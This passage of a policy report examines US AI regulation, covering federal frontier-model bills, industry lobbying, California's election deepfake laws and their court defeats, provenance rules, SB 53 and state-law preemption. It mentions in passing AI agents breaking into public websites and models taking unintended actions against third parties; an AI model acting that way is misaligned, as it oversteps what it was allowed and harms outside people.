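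The companies met the same suspicion in December 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei wanted mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block training or releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that the companies might want to block new competitors. Even Noah (2026), who supports regulation, warned in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* against leaving the solution to Anthropic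 and OpenAI.

The framework's strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff partly address the concern that licensing would favor large companies. They would make it harder for companies to influence officials but would not make compliance cheaper. Harris replied to the concern by saying that the companies' lobbyists fight the regulation their chief executives request, and that they aim "to kill or hobble" every AI bill. This hostility is some evidence that licensing would not favor large companies. But a company can want rules that burden its rivals and still oppose any that would burden itself, so Congress should judge each proposal by whom it binds. Amodei's waiting period would fall first on companies at the frontier, including his own, so it would be a poor way to keep out start-ups.

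The other objection is that rules slow innovation and help China. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trump went further in a post, where he called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and claimed that China would do nothing to hinder AI.

Toner had called the China argument "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said that China regulated its own AI industry quite heavily and faced both economic trouble and American limits on its access to chips. She also thought light rules could increase trust in AI, which would lead people to use it more. Saunders argued that a disaster would do more damage than regulation, as Chernobyl did to nuclear power, and that the United States could not keep a lead if other governments stole its models. Toner was judging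 China's position in 2024, and the gap between the countries can change quickly, but Saunders's point about theft doesn't depend on its size.

Harris replied that chief executives would not ask for regulation if they thought it always impeded innovation. This argument is weak because Amodei, one of the executives he quoted, had accepted that standards might slow development substantially. Harris's better argument was that companies benefit from clear rules, because otherwise they face litigation under decades-old laws and different rules in each state. His own liability proposal would still send some companies to court.

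Meta's opt-out from AI training, which Harris said left Americans as "second class citizens", is a more useful example for federal rules than the delay in Meta's training on British users' posts. Toner attributed that delay to privacy law, but Meta still planned to train on the posts afterwards. If she was right, the law only postponed the training.

Mitchell paid the most attention to how rules can go wrong. She said that a ban on inferring people's gender, for example, might prevent developers from checking whether a model discriminates by gender. She would rather have the government set goals that companies must show they have met, and let researchers work out how to meet them. She cited privacy as a precedent, where researchers set out to protect people's data and found methods with mathematical guarantees.

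### Where federal law stood in December 2026

Blumenthal and Hawley turned one part of their framework into a bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme for advanced AI. Developers could not deploy a model commercially until it met the programme's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the penalty for noncompliance at $1 million a day or more. These requirements are about as firm as Harris could have asked for, but the bill mainly covers testing, which his short list had left out.

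The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. A year later, after AI agents had broken into public websites, the two senators were still asking for a vote and wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

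*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were before Congress by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes, varied its duties with the size of the developer. It also required model cards, the documents that Mitchell had helped to introduce.
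- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, comes closest to the licensing Harris wanted. A company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies, much as Mitchell had suggested to Durbin.

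The SAFE AI Act would go well beyond Harris's list by letting the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but their main criticism is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Liability and licensing therefore both appear in serious proposals, but not in the same one. The comparison leaves out provenance, probably because these bills are mainly about catastrophic risks. This omission is further evidence against Harris's claim that everyone needs the same remedies.

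Companies may already face something close to licensing. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This informal system is a poor version of what Harris proposed, because without a statute AI companies can't look up what they must do to gain approval, as doctors can in the code that governs medical licences. The White House has also moved ahead of Congress on outside audits. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

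## What states can do, and whether Congress should stop them

California moved faster than Congress. On 17 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of the election deepfake bills that Harris had helped to write. Harris told the senators the same day that the bills were awaiting signature. Skadden's *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) quotes Newsom as hoping they would help to combat harmful deepfakes in political advertising. A maker of political parodies sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Within a year, a federal judge had ruled against both laws.

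### The two election laws

AB 2655, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, applied to platforms with more than a million users in California. From 120 days before an election, they had 72 hours after a report to remove manipulated audio or video that gave a false impression of what a candidate had said or done, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)*. At other times they had to have procedures for labelling such material. Arguing for the bill in the Sacramento Bee's *California bill would ban deepfakes could swing election* (2024), Berman cites a poll in which 73% of California voters thought the state government had a responsibility to act.

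AB 2839, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, applied to people who spread deepfakes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839 (Pellerin)* (2024), which analyses a June version of the bill, describes a ban on knowingly distributing deceptive election material with malice. The ban ran for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after it.

The enacted law covered audio or visual media that someone had deliberately created or altered so that a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record. It banned fakes of candidates and elected officials that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and fakes of election officials, ballots or voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Candidates could publish deepfakes of themselves, and anyone could publish satire or parody, but only if they labeled the material as manipulated.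 Broadcasters could also use a disclaimer, and neither they nor websites had to pay damages. Anyone else could be sued for damages by anyone who received the material, even for reposting it.

### What Harris saw in Sacramento

Harris told Blumenthal that technology companies behave differently in public and in private. According to Hendrix's transcript, he had seen lobbyists, sometimes working through industry groups, change "shall" to "may", and he said their changes could make a well-meant bill meaningless. Groups such as CITED, which draft and sponsor bills, would hear that a proposal was too bold and had to be weakened, sometimes over several rounds.

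Harris named no bill, company or lobbyist, so nobody can check how often this happened or what the original wording was. His account is plausible, since companies have a reason to prefer optional duties. But a request to weaken a bill can also be good advice. A narrower version of AB 2839, for example, might have done better in court.

Blumenthal also asked whether California's election law was a good model for Congress and what Harris would add to it. Harris mainly explained what California could not do. He said that state agencies were much smaller than federal ones, and that a budget deficit made it very hard to pass anything with a significant cost. Licensing, registration and liability would be very costly for a state to enforce, perhaps especially for California because so much of the industry is there. He added that the industry's presence might also make such laws politically harder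 to pass.

Harris valued state laws enough to write them, but he thought the most important parts of his programme needed Congress. His argument was convincing for licensing, which needs a staff of experts to examine models, but less so for liability, because victims can bring their own cases and the state mostly has to provide the courts. AB 2839 relied on private lawsuits, and the committee's analysis marked it as having no fiscal effect. A state without money can still write a strong law if it lets other people enforce it, but private enforcement turned out to be one of AB 2839's main weaknesses.

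### AB 2839 and free speech

Christopher Kohls, who publishes as "Mr Reagan", used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement in July 2024. He labelled it parody, but Newsom denounced it and endorsed legislation against such videos. The satire site The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who posts political humour, later joined Kohls's challenge to AB 2839.

Challengers of the California law argued that it restricted political speech because of its content and viewpoint, and that its wording was too vague to follow. California replied that the law regulated only material falsely presented as a record of real events and that it exempted parody. The state pointed to robocalls in a fake Joe Biden voice that had urged people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Its expert said deepfakes spread too quickly for the government to counteract them.

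Judge John Mendez blocked the law provisionally in October 2024 and ruled against it on 29 August 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means available, and he found several ways in which this one did not:

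- It punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one, which he considered discrimination by viewpoint.
- It let almost anybody sue, whereas defamation law limits claims to people whom a falsehood has harmed. Mendez called this the most significant way in which AB 2839 went beyond the recognised exceptions to free speech.
- Its label for satire could fill the whole screen and would "kill the joke".
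- Nobody could reliably predict what would harm a candidate's prospects. Even the state's own lawyer took no position on whether the law covered Kohls's video.

Mendez's reasoning about alternatives was weaker. He relied on the challengers' expert, who said that Community Notes, the user-written corrections on Elon Musk's platform X, and Grok, its chatbot, could work at scale. Their adoption does not show that they can correct a convincing fake released the night before an election. But California had to prove that such alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that it had not.

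He also suggested how the state could write a narrower law. It could ban false statements about when, where and how to vote, or falsehoods that actually interfere with or intimidate voters. It could also allow lawsuits only from candidates harmed by a fake. Such a law might still cover the New Hampshire robocalls, but it would miss many of the realistic fake videos that Harris warned the Senate about.

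### AB 2655 and platform immunity

The case against AB 2655 depended on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites that host other people's posts. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble joined the creators in challenging AB 2655. Aaron Terr of the free-speech group FIRE had objected in *FIRE statement on California's Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act* that the law forced platforms to censor material for the state, including material that was not defamatory.

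Mendez did not decide whether that was right, but ruled on 5 August 2025 that Section 230 overrode the state law. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any provider that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The agreement will end if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

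California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes the appeal as concerning only AB 2655. The challengers responded in March 2026 that Section 230 and the First Amendment each defeat that law, and the institute still listed the case as open in August 2026. Mendez's order on AB 2839 protects only the people who sued, so the state could in theory enforce that law against someone else, who could then cite the order in challenging it.

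The ruling against AB 2655 rested on Section 230, which Congress can amend, so a federal version of that law could remove the obstacle that stopped California. A federal copy of AB 2839 would face the same First Amendment objections as the original, because Congress can't override the Constitution by statute.

This shows that Harris's advice about shalls and mays is incomplete. AB 2839 had firm duties backed by damages, and it still can't be enforced against the people who challenged it. According to Kohls's lawyers, legislators coordinated with Newsom's office to replace a full exception for satire with the labelling rule. If so, a change that made the bill stricter also made it easier to challenge, although Mendez's objection about viewpoint would have remained.

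Other state laws on technology have done better. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block parts of a California law on children's social media addiction, according to Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). In March 2026 it partly reversed an industry victory over another law, which requires platforms to estimate children's ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). Both rulings were preliminary, but they suggest that states have more room to regulate how companies treat the users of their products than what people may say about politicians.

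### The federal election bills

Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told Harris about two federal bills. Her bill with Hawley would have banned deepfakes that pass for a real candidate, and her bill with Senator Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, would have required labels. She said that 18 or 19 states, including Texas and Mississippi, had already acted, but that nothing really protected federal elections.

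Klobuchar accepted that the Constitution would not let the ban cover satire, which makes the ban more cautious than AB 2839. Her bills would also have left state laws in place. Both had passed the Senate Rules Committee, but she said Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader, had an issue with them. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, had urged senators not to advance federal election-AI bills because they would chill political speech. Both of Klobuchar's bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

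### What California managed next

Harris had more success with provenance. A 2024 California law by Senator Josh Becker requires generative AI developers to put provenance data in the images, video and audio their systems produce. The law took effect at the start of August 2026, and Harris appeared with Becker at a news conference about it, according to Local News Matters' *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI generated online content* (2026).

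A second law, from 2025 and sponsored by CITED, extends the system to the platforms where people see the content. Large platforms must let users inspect provenance data from January 2027, and new cameras and similar devices must support it from 2028, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office. Harris's Senate testimony did not include this duty for platforms.

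These laws do not ban publishing deepfakes, so they avoid the central problem with AB 2839. They are also less powerful, because voters have to look at the data and understand it, and people can still get around the rules by using open-weight models. Becker's office accepts that transparency alone can't prevent election misinformation.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a better test of Harris's doubts about what a state can afford. It applies to developers of the most powerful models and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

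SB 53 imposes binding requirements, and California could afford it because companies write the frameworks themselves and the state doesn't need a large agency to approve models in advance. The weakness is that each company largely decides what goes into its own framework. The law also doesn't require an independent audit, so the attorney general may struggle to find out whether a company has complied.

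SB 53 also leaves out all the remedies on Harris's short list. It requires no licence or registration, gives the victims of an AI system no new right to sue its developer, and does not deal with provenance. It is closer to the disclosure and whistleblower protection the other three witnesses requested. Harris was therefore right that California would not soon pass licensing or broad liability, but he underestimated how useful a less demanding law could be.

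He seems to have come to accept this. In *California Is Getting its 'AI Act' Together* (2025), Harris and CITED's director, Drew Liebert, called SB 53 an "initial but important effort". They also listed the legislature's failures that year: it had shelved a bill that would have made companies assess how automated systems affect decisions about housing, jobs and credit, and it had not made platforms pay when they harm children. Liability had advanced a little, because some of the new laws stopped companies from escaping responsibility for harmful algorithms.

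### One national standard or many state laws?

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The best argument for it is the one Harris gave the Senate, that companies pay more when every state has different rules. A state's AI rules are also hard to confine to that state. A company will probably not build a separate image generator for California, so California's legislators can end up setting rules for people in Ohio who never voted for them.

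Liebert and Harris agree that Congress would ideally set a strong national framework. Until it does, they consider state action necessary, and they call efforts in Washington to override state protections "misguided". This is consistent with Harris's Senate testimony. He asked for a federal law to replace the patchwork of state laws, and banning state laws without passing a federal one would leave nothing in their place.

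States can also reduce the cost of differing rules by coordinating. Becker timed his provenance law to match the European Union's rules, which saves money for companies that sell in both places. According to his own announcement, the academics who led work on the European code said the California law had been instrumental in shaping it. Coordinating laws on bias or liability would be much harder, where states disagree about what companies owe people.

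The Senate has already rejected preemption without a federal replacement. On 1 July 2025 it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators could vote for removal without supporting the state laws. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed removing the moratorium, had told the witnesses in 2024 that she wanted a federal privacy law that would override state ones. She objected to suspending state protections with no federal law to replace them.

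President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order criticised Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, which is similar to the bill that California shelved. Litigation over the Colorado law followed. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an act of Congress.

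Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, long before anyone could make a convincing deepfake at home. Nearly thirty years later, it was enough to defeat AB 2655, a state law on deepfakes, and it did not replace that law with a federal duty to remove them. A broad preemption clause written today could likewise block state laws on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

None of the three main frontier bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford compared in December 2026 would override stronger state laws. That is sensible for the FRONTIER Act in particular, because it sets no binding safety standards. If it overrode state laws, companies could stop following SB 53 and would have no binding safety standards to meet in its place.
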